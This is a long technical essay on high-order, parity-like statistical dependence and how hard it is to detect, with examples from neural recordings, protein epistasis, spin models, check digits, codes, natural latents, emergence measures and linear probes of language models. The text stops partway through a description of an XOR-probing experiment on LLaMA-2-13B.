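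The remaining 10% could be at any order from three to ten. However, a large parity is easier to notice among neurons than among fair coins, because neurons fire rarely. Suppose ten cells each fire independently in 2% of windows, and an eleventh fires whenever an odd number of them do. Usually at most one of the ten fires, so the rule behaves almost like OR. Each of the ten then has a correlation of about 0.26 with the eleventh, much stronger than most correlations in the retina.

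Rare firing also makes the pairwise model look good. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham proved in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems* (2009) that the model fits almost any distribution if the average number of cells firing per window is well below one. Ten cells that each fire once a second produce 0.2 spikes per window on average. If they were independent, three or more would fire together in only about one window in 1,200, so three-way interactions would have few chances to affect the result.

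In this range, the pairwise model misses a share of the dependence that grows in proportion to the number of cells, whatever the true distribution. A good fit to ten cells therefore doesn't predict a good fit to a thousand. Shorter windows improve the fit, but they also strengthen the correlations between successive windows, which these models ignore. Roudi and colleagues concluded that most studies of neurons had been close to this range. Their objection removes much of the evidence for low-order structure in large groups of neurons, but it isn't evidence of high-order structure.

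### Larger groups

In *Sparse low-order interaction network underlies a highly correlated and learnable neural population code*, Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011) studied 99 cells in a salamander retina. The pairwise model worked well for the retina's responses to random flicker, but gave inaccurate frequencies for the most common patterns in its responses to natural films. Ganmor and colleagues attribute the difference partly to high-order statistics in the films and partly to the retina's circuitry.

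They then built a model with terms for whichever groups of cells the data supported. It had hundreds of terms for pairs and triples, tens for groups of four and one for a group of five. With 450 parameters, it was already more accurate than the pairwise model, which had almost 5,000.

This model's low order is partly a result of the method. Ganmor and colleagues added a term for a group of cells only if there were more than ten time windows in which exactly those cells fired and all the others were silent. A group of thirty cells that rarely fire would almost never meet this condition, so the model could not include a term for them.

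Other tests of large groups use summary statistics. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* counts how many cells fire together in each time window. If all the recorded cells together followed an even-parity rule, this count would never be odd, which would reveal the rule. But if the rule covered only an unknown half of the cells and the other half fired at random often enough, the total would be odd about as often as even, and the count would not reveal the rule.

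*The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models for large cortical populations* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) tested the pairwise model in four cortical areas of freely moving rats. The share of the multi-information that the model captured was close to 100% for the smallest groups of neurons, fell to about 20% for groups of around 40, and then levelled off.

The figure for large groups may be too low. It depends on the entropy of the data, and the estimated entropy stopped rising at about 40 neurons. Olsen and colleagues used roughly 450,000 windows, and with that many windows, an estimate based only on how often each pattern occurs cannot exceed 18.8 bits. The entropy of 40 independent neurons that each fire five times a second would reach this limit. Underestimating the entropy exaggerates the total dependence and makes the pairwise model seem worse. However, Olsen and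 colleagues report checks in which the limited data had no substantial effect.

They also give the figures needed to divide the dependence among one group of 15 neurons by order. With 80-millisecond windows, pairs account for about 50% of the dependence, triples for another 13%, and all higher orders together for 38%. But there are only about 112,000 windows for 32,768 possible patterns, so sampling error could account for a good part of the 38%.

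*Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports another fault in pairwise models of large groups of cortical neurons. The models predict long periods in which up to 90% of the neurons are active, but the recordings contain no such periods. Something beyond the pairwise terms must prevent them in real cortex.

### Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex

The distance between neurons also matters. In *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010) recorded groups of three to six neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. They showed the animals random checkerboards so that patterns in the images would not create correlations between the neurons.

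Ohiorhenuan and colleagues counted the pairwise model as failing when one minute of data favoured a perfect model over it by more than 32 to 1. The pairwise model fitted 79 of 80 triples of neurons at least 600 micrometres apart. It failed in 15 of 38 recordings of neurons within 300 micrometres of one another. Those failures were in 5 of the 23 triples and 10 of the 15 larger groups.

This criterion measures how confidently a deviation can be detected, not how large it is. The deviations had little effect on how much information the neurons carried about the image. The groups had at most six neurons, so the study couldn't detect dependence above order six.

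Low-order statistics can reveal something about the dependence even when these models have high-order terms. *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns* describes work by Yu and colleagues on groups of ten neurons in the visual cortex of cats. A thresholded Gaussian model, in which each neuron receives a normally distributed input and fires when the input is high enough, fitted better than the pairwise maximum-entropy model. The thresholded Gaussian has high-order interactions, yet Yu and colleagues set all its parameters from pairwise statistics. This would not have worked for a parity of fair bits, which has the same pairwise statistics as independent coins.

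### Mutations in proteins

Protein studies usually concern the degree of a label. The inputs are the amino acids at several sites, and the label is a measurement of the protein's function, such as how strongly it binds to a target. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on others. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* explains that strong high-order epistasis would make a protein's function hard to predict even from the functions of similar proteins.

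Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that earlier studies overestimated epistasis and so made proteins seem more complex than they are. Many of these studies measured every effect relative to one reference protein. Suppose an experiment tests all 1,024 variants of a protein with ten sites and two options at each. The three-way effect of three mutations on the reference protein is calculated from only eight measurements, so an error or a local peculiarity in any of them strongly affects the result. A Fourier coefficient averages over all 1,024. Park and colleagues reached their conclusion using an averaging method of this kind and allowing for nonlinearity in the measurements.

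Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) dispute this in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They argue that the new method Park and colleagues used to reanalyse 20 datasets is exactly equivalent to the least-squares fits in many of the original studies. A polynomial of degree 2 in bits written as 0 and 1 still has degree 2 when the bits are written as ±1, so the best pairwise fit makes the same predictions and explains the same share of the variance in both notations. Dupic and colleagues think the two sides differ only in how they interpret the parameters.

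Analyses in both notations need to allow for noise. Independent measurement errors spread evenly over all 1,024 Fourier coefficients, of which 968 have degree 3 or more. If errors cause 5% of the variance in the measurements, high-order terms will appear to explain almost 5% even when the protein has no high-order interactions.

The scale of measurement can also create interactions. Suppose three mutations each halve a protein's activity. On a logarithmic scale, their effects add up. On the raw scale, the activities are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ for zero to three mutations. Pairwise interactions then account for about 10% of the variance across the eight variants, and the three-way interaction for about 0.4%. An assay that cannot register values above or below certain limits has a similar effect.

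Correcting for the scale wouldn't hide a pure parity in these studies. If activity is high for an odd number of mutations and low for an even number, changing the scale changes only those two values, and the difference between them is still a single term of full degree.

A low degree among a few sites in one protein doesn't limit the degree across the whole sequence. If a function contained a parity of 100 sites and an experiment varied only two of them, the parity would look like a pairwise interaction, because the other 98 sites would contribute only a fixed sign. Different amino acids at those 98 sites could reverse the interaction.

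Other researchers study the order of dependence among sites in natural protein sequences. Roudi and colleagues consider the evidence for pairwise models stronger here than for neurons. Even at highly conserved sites, the most common amino acid rarely exceeds 90%, so a sequence of 100 sites would have a less common amino acid at ten or more of them on average. Their explanation for why pairwise models fit small groups of neurons well therefore doesn't apply to these sequences.

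### Magnets with four-spin rules

Physics has models in which pairs and triples provide no information at all. The Ising gauge model is a square grid with a spin of +1 or −1 on each edge. Its energy is

H = −J × (sum over all small squares of the product of the square's four spins).

At zero temperature, every one of these products is +1. At infinite temperature, the spins are independent fair coins.

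Flipping the four spins that meet at one corner of the grid shows which averages can differ between the two temperatures. Each square touching that corner contains two of these spins, so the product of its spins doesn't change, and the new state is as likely as the old one. Any product of spins that changes sign under such a flip therefore averages zero. Only products whose edges form closed loops are unaffected by all such flips. The smallest loop is a single square, which has four edges, so every moment of degree 1 to 3 is the same as for fair coins.

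The grid has 512 spins and its edges wrap around, so it has 256 squares. Each spin belongs to two squares, so the products for all the squares multiply to +1 whatever the spins are, and only 255 of the rules are independent. The cold state therefore has 255 bits of dependence, all at order four.

In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained networks to distinguish cold states from hot ones. On the gauge model, a fully connected network with 100 hidden units did no better than guessing. The same kind of network reached 99% accuracy on square ice, another model with 512 spins. In cold square ice, two of the four spins at each corner point one way and two point the other, so pairs of these spins have an average product of −⅓. Covariances can therefore distinguish cold square ice from fair coins, but they can't do this for cold states of the gauge model.

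A convolutional network classified all 10,000 test states of the gauge model correctly. The rule, a parity of four bits, was easy to find because it is local and repeats across each state. There are about 2.8 billion ways to choose four spins from 512, but each patch the network processes has only eight spins, and so only 70 groups of four. Each state also contains 256 examples of the rule.

Carrasquilla and Melko checked what the convolutional network had learned. After they flipped a small share of the spins in the cold states, the network classified most of these states as hot. When they cut cold states into four pieces and joined pieces from different states, it still classified the results as cold. The network had learned the four-spin rules and did not use the longer loops that run across the whole grid.

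*Phase Transitions in Particle Physics* (2023) lists principal component analysis among the methods that have successfully identified phases in classical systems. But it would fail on the raw spins of the gauge model, because their covariance matrix is the same as that of independent coin flips. A physicist could avoid this by supplying the product of the spins around each square as a new variable, but would first have to know the rule.

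### Check digits, codes and hashes

Engineers create much higher-order dependence on purpose. A 13-digit ISBN identifies a book, and its last digit lets a computer detect typing errors. The rule is to multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3, and to choose the last digit so that the products add up to a multiple of ten. The twelve digits 978-0-306-40615 give 93, so the last digit must be 7.

This rule contains an exact parity. Multiplying a digit by 3 doesn't change whether it is odd, and the total must be even, so every valid ISBN contains an even number of odd digits (six in the example). Most ISBNs start with 978, which leaves ten digits linked by the parity. If the nine digits before the check digit were random, any nine of the ten would be independent. Publishers don't assign numbers at random, but a slight imbalance between odd and even digits creates little dependence among fewer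 than ten of them. If each of the nine digits were odd 45% of the time, independently of the others, the covariance between the parity of one of them and that of the check digit would be about 0.00000001.

Error-correcting codes use several parities at once. Richard Hamming's seven-bit code adds three check bits to four data bits a, b, c and d:

abd, acd and bcd.

If one of the seven bits flips, the set of checks that fail identifies it. For example, flipping a violates the first two checks, while flipping d violates all three. Any three of the seven bits are independent when the data bits are random, and the code's three bits of dependence are all at order four. Many modern codes also use checks that each involve only a few bits out of thousands, because they make decoding fast. In a random linear code, a typical check involves about half the bits.

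Encryption is meant to conceal dependence from anyone without the key. In its simplest form, the one-time pad, the sender multiplies each message bit by a random key bit. The message bit, the key bit and the encrypted bit then follow the three-bit parity rule, but the message and the encrypted text are independent. If the sender uses the same key for two messages, the product of the two encrypted bits at each position equals the product of the two message bits, which is a dependence of order four that doesn't involve the key.

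Modern ciphers stretch a short key into a long stream of bits. Encrypting a million zeros with a 256-bit key can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, so the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. If each output bit on its own looks like a fair coin, the stream has at least 999,744 bits of dependence. Some of this dependence must appear within any 257 of the bits, because 257 independent fair coins have more possible outcomes than there are keys. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can distinguish a good cipher's output from random bits, but nobody has proved this.

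A cryptographic hash condenses a file of any length to a short string, such as 256 bits, used to identify the file. Designers aim for each output bit to behave like a random function of the input. For a 1,000-bit file, such a function would have more than 99.8% of its squared weight on terms of degree 450 to 550, spread over an enormous number of tiny coefficients. The function has a high degree, but no single parity predicts it, so Gaussian elimination would not help even without noise.

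### Does digital data count as natural?

Barcodes, network traffic and web pages are ordinary datasets, and they contain exact dependence that can't be detected from pairs or triples of variables, so some recorded data does have high-order structure. These datasets count as natural if natural data means whatever people record without altering it for an experiment.

Digital data is weak evidence about how often high-degree dependence arises without design. Engineers chose its rules so that each check responds to a change in any of its bits, or so that outsiders cannot recognise a pattern. Computers also correct errors, which protects products of many bits from noise. The Ising gauge model falls between designed and natural data. A theorist chose its rule, but the rule is local and identical everywhere, like many laws of physics.

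Digital rules also differ from an unknown law of nature because people have written them down. A collection of web pages contains many ISBNs and also pages that explain how to calculate the last digit, often with worked examples. A learner that can follow those explanations doesn't need to find the rule from averages.

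## Could a useful abstraction be carried by a parity?

Parity bits help computers catch errors in stored or transmitted data, but people don't use them to think about the world. Concepts such as "temperature" and "dog" are more broadly useful because each is a short summary that helps people predict many other things. If such a summary were a parity of many variables, linear methods would miss it, and ordinary neural network training probably would too. John Wentworth, who studies why different minds form the same concepts, has made two relevant arguments, one about what the world conserves and the other about what observers can know. They lead to different conclusions about parities.

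### What survives over long distances

Wentworth compares the physical world to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Physical forces act locally, so the heat of a toaster reaches a distant thermometer only through many layers of air. Each layer can lose information about the toaster but can't regain what earlier layers lost. So the amount of information must eventually level off, and from then on each layer holds the same information about the toaster as the one before.

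Wentworth proved that the layers can carry this information only through an exact constraint, in which some quantity computed from one layer always equals some quantity computed from the next. For a closed box of gas, the layers are moments in time. Energy, volume and the number of molecules stay the same from one moment to the next, while collisions scramble almost everything else. He believes that most human concepts summarise information that stays relevant far away, so he expects them to be estimates of conserved quantities.

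Sometimes the constraint becomes exact only gradually. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent error of about 1 cm. After 20 rounds, a single string is typically off by about 4.5 cm, while the average length of all the strings in that round is typically off by only about 1 cm. Further rounds hardly change the error in the average.

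### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions for a summary of what separate parts of a system share. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. It satisfies mediation if the parts are independent once its value is known, and redundancy if each part alone determines its value. A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for widely separated chunks of gas at equilibrium, because it can be measured from any one chunk, and a chunk's other details don't help predict the other chunks.

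Both conditions tolerate small errors, and both depend on the choice of parts. If the parts are single flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the flips are independent given the bias, but one flip reveals little about it. If the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. Wentworth has also used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that an observer can still recover the latent after ignoring any one part.

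Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. If two parts are independent given a mediator, whatever they share must pass through it, including anything both parts reveal. Suppose two people make the same predictions about the parts but explain them with different latents, both satisfying mediation. If one person's latent is natural, it must be a function of the other's, and only natural latents have this guarantee.

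An exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. This condition doesn't limit the degree of the constraint, so it allows a parity.

### Why useful concepts tolerate missing details

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth considers a function with a million input bits and one output bit, with the output for each input set by a separate coin flip, and asks how much someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits knows about the output.

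The unknown bits have 2⁵⁰ possible values, or about 10¹⁵. A separate coin flip set the output for each value, so almost exactly half of these outputs are +1. The share typically differs from one half by about 0.000000015, so the observer has roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output.

Almost all functions of a million bits behave this way, and real observers never know every detail. Wentworth concludes that useful concepts must come from the unusual functions that are insensitive to most of their inputs. He mentions voting as a likely example. If 50 of a million random votes are missing, the known votes still determine the majority about 96% of the time.

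A parity of all million bits is even more sensitive than a random function, since a single missing bit removes all information about it. The argument is much weaker for a parity of only 20 of the bits. If the 50 unknown bits are chosen at random, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them belongs to the parity. The need for insensitivity therefore counts against very large parities, but a parity of moderate size could still be useful to someone who already knew which bits to multiply.

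### A parity that never changes

A commenter on Wentworth's post replied with an example of a conserved quantity that is not insensitive. In a row of fair coins, some coins turn over at each step, always an even number of them. Each turned coin reverses the sign of the parity, so an even number leaves it unchanged. Here are three steps with four coins:

| Step | Coins | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | + − + + | − |
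| Second and third coins turn over | + + − + | − |
| All four coins turn over | − − + − | − |

Each row on its own is a uniformly random string, and the rule cannot be inferred from a collection of unrelated rows. Yet the rule conserves the parity exactly, as an isolated system conserves energy.

If the parts are the coins of one row, the parity fails both conditions. It fails even the weaker form of redundancy, because any 99 of the 100 coins together give no information about it. It also fails mediation, because the coins are independent until someone learns the parity, after which any 99 of them determine the last.

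If the parts are two complete rows at distant times, the parity meets both conditions. Either row determines it, and once it is known, the rest of the first row gives almost no information about the second. The rows need to be some distance apart because, in the commenter's version, small changes are more likely than large ones. The probability that a particular set of k coins turns over is proportional to 2^(−k), for even k, so each coin turns over about a third of the time. Neighbouring rows of 100 coins share about 9 bits of information, and the parity is only one of them. Rows five steps apart still share the whole bit of parity, but only about 0.001 bits of other information.

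The covariance between a coin and its own later state also shrinks by a factor of three per step, to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 20 steps. The covariances between different coins are exactly zero from the start. If every set with an even number of coins were equally likely to be turned over, all covariances between the rows would be zero after one step. Distant rows are therefore like the two blocks of bits that share only their parity, and canonical correlation analysis would find nothing.

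The commenters disagreed about whether this parity behaves like energy. One treated the coins of a single row as the parts of the system, and said that the parity is not a natural latent. Another treated the rows at different times as the parts, and said that the parity does just what energy does. Each was right for the parts they chose, but the thread ended without agreement.

An observer can estimate temperature under both choices of parts, from a piece of the gas or from the whole gas at a later time. The observer can determine the parity of the coins only when each part is a complete row. Wentworth's two arguments lead to the same conclusion about gases because energy is both conserved and insensitive, but the parity is conserved without being insensitive.

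A single row can also have parity as a natural latent if its total parity is known to be even. The left and right halves then always have equal parities and are otherwise independent, so their common parity is an exact natural latent. But each way of splitting the row in two gives a different latent, and 100 coins can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. People who examined different chunks of gas, by contrast, would all find the same temperature.

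### Misread coins and missing tiles

Reading errors make a large conserved parity much less useful. Suppose an observer reads 100 coins and misreads each one 1% of the time. By the noise formula given earlier, the parities read at two different times then have a correlation of 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. The information they share falls from one bit to about 0.0002 bits. Even someone who already knew to multiply all the coins would need tens of thousands of pairs of rows to confirm the connection.

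Wentworth and Lorell measure a failure of redundancy by how much uncertainty about the latent remains after an observer sees one part. Here, one row of readings leaves 0.987 bits of uncertainty about the true parity, out of a possible 1, so the parity is hardly even an approximate natural latent of the readings. By contrast, an estimate of the share of heads from the same row would usually be wrong by only about one percentage point.

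Occasional errors in the rule would also weaken the parity a little at each step, as they did with the stairwell lamp. This loss did not affect the strings because each round contained many copies whose errors averaged out. An observer of the coins can also use repetition. Taking the majority of three readings of each coin raises the correlation between the two parities from 0.018 to about 0.89.

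People do use a conserved parity in the fifteen puzzle, which has 15 numbered tiles and one gap in a square frame. The parity depends on the order of the tiles and the position of the gap, and sliding a tile never changes it. The puzzle can be solved only if the parity has the right value, so half of all arrangements are unsolvable. The parity is useful because a player can see every tile. If two tiles were face down, the player could not tell whether a solution exists, because swapping those two would reverse the parity.

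### Is "this is a dog" hidden from single atoms?

Everyday concepts raise a related problem for natural latents. A commenter on Wentworth's work pointed out that the state of one atom is consistent with a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" seems to be synergistic information about the atoms. A fragment of DNA can still identify the dog, as can a chunk large enough to recognise. But a precisely engineered nanomachine might have no small part that reveals what the whole is doing, because an arm could be in the same position during two different tasks.

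The commenter considered treating the moments of a video as the parts, since each moment shows the whole dog. This would satisfy redundancy, as the complete rows of coins do. But the commenter thought this solution too modest, because many concepts seem to describe how parts work together at a single moment.

Wentworth agreed that the problem was open. He replied that requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strong a condition, and that requiring only that the dog remain recognisable when any one atom is removed is too weak. He would prefer a condition based on samples. If most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the dog, then the distribution of the atoms, given that it is a dog, should have some simple form. He noted that a construction based on XOR is a counterexample to the obvious version of this idea, because it can make any 2% of the variables reveal something that smaller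 groups contain no information about.

The construction works like secret sharing, a technique for dividing a secret among several people. One secret bit can be divided among three people by giving two of them random bits and the third the product of those bits and the secret. All three can recover the secret by multiplying their bits, but any two learn nothing about it. Repeating the procedure with new random bits for every possible group of 20 lets any 20 people out of 1,000 recover the secret. Any 20 people then hold a complete set of bits, while any 19 lack at least one bit from every set.

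However, each person belongs to about 7 × 10³⁹ groups and must hold one bit for each. Wentworth pointed out that such a construction requires enormous variables, and suggested that his condition might still work with a reasonable limit on their size.

However, other ways of sharing secrets need far less space. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme uses a polynomial of degree 19 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each person its value at a different point. Any 20 values determine the polynomial, while 19 leave every possible secret equally likely. With arithmetic on a set of 1,024 numbers, each of the 1,000 people needs only ten bits. Only a very strict limit on the size of the variables would therefore exclude this scheme.

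Single-bit variables are enough if, as in Wentworth's condition, only *most* samples must determine the secret. Suppose there are 2,000 random hidden bits, one of which is the secret, and 100,000 visible bits, each the parity of a random subset of about half the hidden bits. About 99.9% of samples of 2,010 visible bits determine the secret. Yet almost certainly, every group of 150 visible bits looks like independent fair coin flips and reveals nothing about the secret. So limiting the size of the variables can't solve the problem by itself.

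These constructions are error-correcting codes, and nothing suggests that the atoms of a dog form one. More likely, each small region contains a tiny amount of information about the animal. The commenter noted, for example, that the edge of a fixed frame is more likely to contain flesh if the animal is an elephant. If 100,000 independent clues each point to the right animal 50.5% of the time, a majority vote of them is right about 99.9% of the time. When the label is a parity of many fair bits, each bit on its own gives no information about the label, so there are no such weak clues to add up.

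The commenter later suggested building concepts in levels, with molecules as abstractions over atoms and larger structures as abstractions over molecules, but said this didn't fully work yet. In such a hierarchy, "dog" could have a very high degree as a function of the atoms and still be reachable in small steps, as in a hierarchical staircase function.

### Emergence defined as synergy

Some researchers go further and define emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack, in terms of synergy. In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas, Mediano and colleagues call a feature computed from a system's present state emergent of order k if it provides information about the system's future that no group of k or fewer parts provides. They proved that such a feature exists if and only if the parts contain synergistic information of that order about the future.

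Rosas and colleagues' first example is almost the same as the row of coins. The bits start at random, and the next state is a random string that has the same parity with a fixed probability. No bit or smaller group of bits predicts any later bit, but the parity of all the bits predicts the next parity. They compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost" that persists without any single part affecting it or being affected by it. In their second example, the parity of all the bits determines the next value of the first bit. They call this downward causation.

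Measuring synergy directly in a large system takes too much data, so Rosas and colleagues also give a simpler test. A researcher proposes a feature, measures how much information it provides about its own future, and subtracts the information that each part alone provides about that future. A positive result is enough to establish emergence of order 1. If the parity stays the same at each step with probability 0.9, the result is 0.53 bits.

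Several more familiar features also pass the test, including the type of moving pattern in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours) and a monkey's wrist position, as estimated from 64 electrodes on its brain. These results do not show that such features resemble parities, because at order 1 the test excludes only information available from single parts. A feature that depends on pairs of parts can pass, and so can an ordinary average.

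The example of the average comes from *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025), which studies particles that move at random along a line. Even when the particles do not interact, their centre of mass can count as emergent. According to the paper's formulas, the centre of mass of ten independent particles that have taken ten steps provides 1.73 bits of information about its own next position, while the particles taken separately provide a total of 0.69 bits. The test for emergence subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives a positive result of 1.04 bits. But the centre of mass is a function of degree 1, which linear methods find easily. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such features "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent.

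Researchers also disagree about how to divide information into synergistic and other parts. Sevostianov and Feinerman say that the standard framework has a "persistent self-contradiction", which their own theory is meant to remove. The dispute matters less for a parity of fair bits. No smaller group of those bits contains any information about the parity, so any sensible method must count the parity's one bit of information as entirely synergistic.

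Varley (2022) points out in *Flickering Emergences* that these measures are also averages, so a feature that usually helps prediction can mislead at particular moments. If the parity survives a step with probability 0.9, knowing it provides 0.85 bits in the usual case. In the other 10% of steps, it points to the wrong half of the possible strings and contributes −2.3 bits. The average is still 0.53 bits, but Varley argues that theories of emergence should account for these misleading steps.

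Emergence in this sense also depends on the choice of parts. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, accept this and argue that a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers when the parts change. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) describes how larger-scale variables can absorb the synergy among smaller ones. For the conserved parity, one new variable is enough to absorb it. If we replace the bits with their running products, the last variable is the parity of the whole row. That variable predicts its own future without the others, so the system no longer has emergence by this definition.

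## Could a hidden high-degree dependence be found?

Suppose a dataset has 100 columns of bits, each recorded as +1 or -1. Each column looks like fair coin flips, but the product of one unknown group of ten columns averages 0.1 instead of zero, so it is +1 in 55% of the rows. Any nine of these ten columns are independent. Finding the group requires enough data and enough computation, and one requirement can be much easier to meet than the other.

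### Enough data, too many candidates

With 20,000 rows, the average product of an unrelated group differs from zero by about 0.007 through sampling error, so the right group stands out clearly, as in the earlier example with wrong labels. A plain search may still have to check all 1.7 × 10¹³ groups, which would take about 200 days at a million groups per second.

With 1,000 columns instead of 100, the same 20,000 rows would still be enough to identify the right group more than 99 times in 100. But the same machine would need about eight billion years to check all 2.6 × 10²³ groups. The number of rows required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, while the time for a plain search grows in proportion to the number of groups. Faster algorithms for noisy parity reduce the search time, but it still grows faster than the number of rows required.

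A search that finds nothing rules out only dependence on the groups of columns it tested. An analyst can test all 79 million groups of up to five columns among 100 in less than two minutes, but this does not rule out dependence on a product of ten columns.

### Why a hidden parity can look random

A test that only detected whether the data contains some dependence could also be used to find the columns involved. The analyst would replace one column with fresh coin flips and run the test again. If the column belonged to the group, all the data would now be independent coin flips; otherwise, the dependence would remain. Repeating this for each of the 100 columns would reveal the whole group.

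An efficient test for a hidden parity would therefore give an efficient method of finding it. The same holds for the noisy parity problem, because the label can be treated as one of the columns. If that problem is as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient test can distinguish data containing a large noisy parity from coin flips. An efficient test would then give almost the same results with or without the parity, so its failure to find one is very weak evidence that none is there.

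The hardness assumption concerns parities whose size grows with the number of columns. For a parity of ten columns among 100, 200 of the machines described above would finish the search in a day.

### What narrows the search

Knowing how the data arose can shorten the list of candidates. Someone who knew how the stairwell lamp worked would start by testing the product of all the presses. In a similar example from *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a learner that sees only the output of a market simulator has to discover its structure, but also having the simulator's code can remove most of that work.

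Partial knowledge helps too. If the columns have a natural order and only neighbours interact, the group must be ten consecutive columns, which leaves 91 candidates. About 5,000 rows are then enough, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

Experiments can remove the need to search through groups of inputs. Suppose a system has 100 input bits, and its outcome has a correlation of 0.1 with the parity of ten of them. An experimenter fixes the inputs and runs the system 2,000 times. The average outcome is close to +0.1 or −0.1, with a sampling error of about 0.02, so its sign is almost always clear. Flipping one input and repeating the trials reverses the sign if that input belongs to the parity, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Testing every input takes about 200,000 trials, ten times as much data as passive observation requires.

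This method assumes the errors vary from trial to trial. If the same input always produced the same error, the experimenter could instead compare random pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. The product of the two outcomes would average −0.01 if that bit belongs to the parity and +0.01 if it doesn't, so about 160,000 pairs per bit would be enough.

Records of intermediate results, such as running products, also break the search into small parts, just as they make learning easier. Observing a process for longer can help in a similar way. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes an experiment that hid some outputs of a rule based on XOR. Data covering one time step determined none of the hidden outputs. Data covering two steps gave, on average, about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns, enough to determine every hidden output.

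### Information for a limited observer

Mutual information counts a parity in full whether or not anyone can make use of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the observer. It starts with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The surprise of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in V can achieve for Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. The usable information is the difference:

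I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Let Y be the parity of three fair bits. If V contains only logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the bits into a probability, the usable information is zero. If V contains every function, the usable information is 1 bit, the same as the mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the two measures always agree when V is unrestricted. It also gives the example of encryption, which makes the information in a text unusable to an observer without the key.

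Processing data can never increase its mutual information with a target, but Xu and colleagues point out that it can increase usable information. For example, adding the product of the three bits as a fourth variable raises the usable information for logistic regression from 0 bits to 1. They also proved that usable information can be estimated reliably from data, even with many variables. But the estimate requires finding a good predictor in V, and if V contains all parities, finding one is the same search as before.

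Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in a dataset into structure and noise for an observer with limited computing time. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate similar ones, within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimises

length of the program + average surprise of the data.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of its structure. The average surprise is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

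Finzi and colleagues apply this to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed as a good cipher stretches its key. For an output of n bits, the time-bounded entropy is close to n and the epiplexity is close to a constant, although the ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. In the earlier example of a million-bit cipher stream, an efficient observer without the key would see almost a million bits of noise and hardly any structure.

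By contrast, the formal definition counts a fixed hidden parity as structure even if nobody could find it, because the time limit applies to running the program, not to finding it. With 200,000 rows of the example data, a program that lists the ten columns reduces the surprise by about 1,400 bits. The list takes only 44 bits, and multiplying the columns is fast.

In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One of their estimates is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the network never learns the parity, its loss doesn't fall, and the parity adds nothing to the estimate. They mention that restricting the definition to models that a particular training procedure can reach would remove this discrepancy between the definition and the estimate.

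*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure of Xu and colleagues to compare the internal representations of two networks. The measure limits the complexity of the function that translates one representation into the other. When that function must be linear, the measure shows how much information a network has already made easy to read.

### Reading a network with a linear probe

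A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a feature of the input from a network's internal activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and W and b are weights that an analyst fits to labelled examples without changing the network. A linear method cannot extract a parity from the raw bits, but a probe can predict the parity from the activations if the network has already computed it.

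*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* shows this in a small transformer that learned a rule based on the XOR of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, a probe could partly recover the neighbouring cells but predicted their XOR no better than chance. After the second layer, it predicted the XOR with 98.4% accuracy.

Large language models do something similar with more complicated features. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave six models sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the models' activations could recover the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The activations contained information that correlations of order one could not explain. Predictions based on the activations were also often better than the model's final output, so a probe can sometimes reveal more than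 the model's answers do.

### XORs of unrelated features

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a network that represents two features often represents their XOR as well. The AI researcher Sam Marks thought this was absurd, and in 2024 he tried to disprove it by testing whether language models represent XORs that they have no obvious reason to compute.

He used Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B and about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand". Half contained the word "not", and he put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each statement. He then fitted probes to the 5,120 activations at the final full stop in layer 14, using 80% of the statements, and tested the probes on the rest. He had to test on new statements because a probe can usually fit any labels when there are more activations than training statements.

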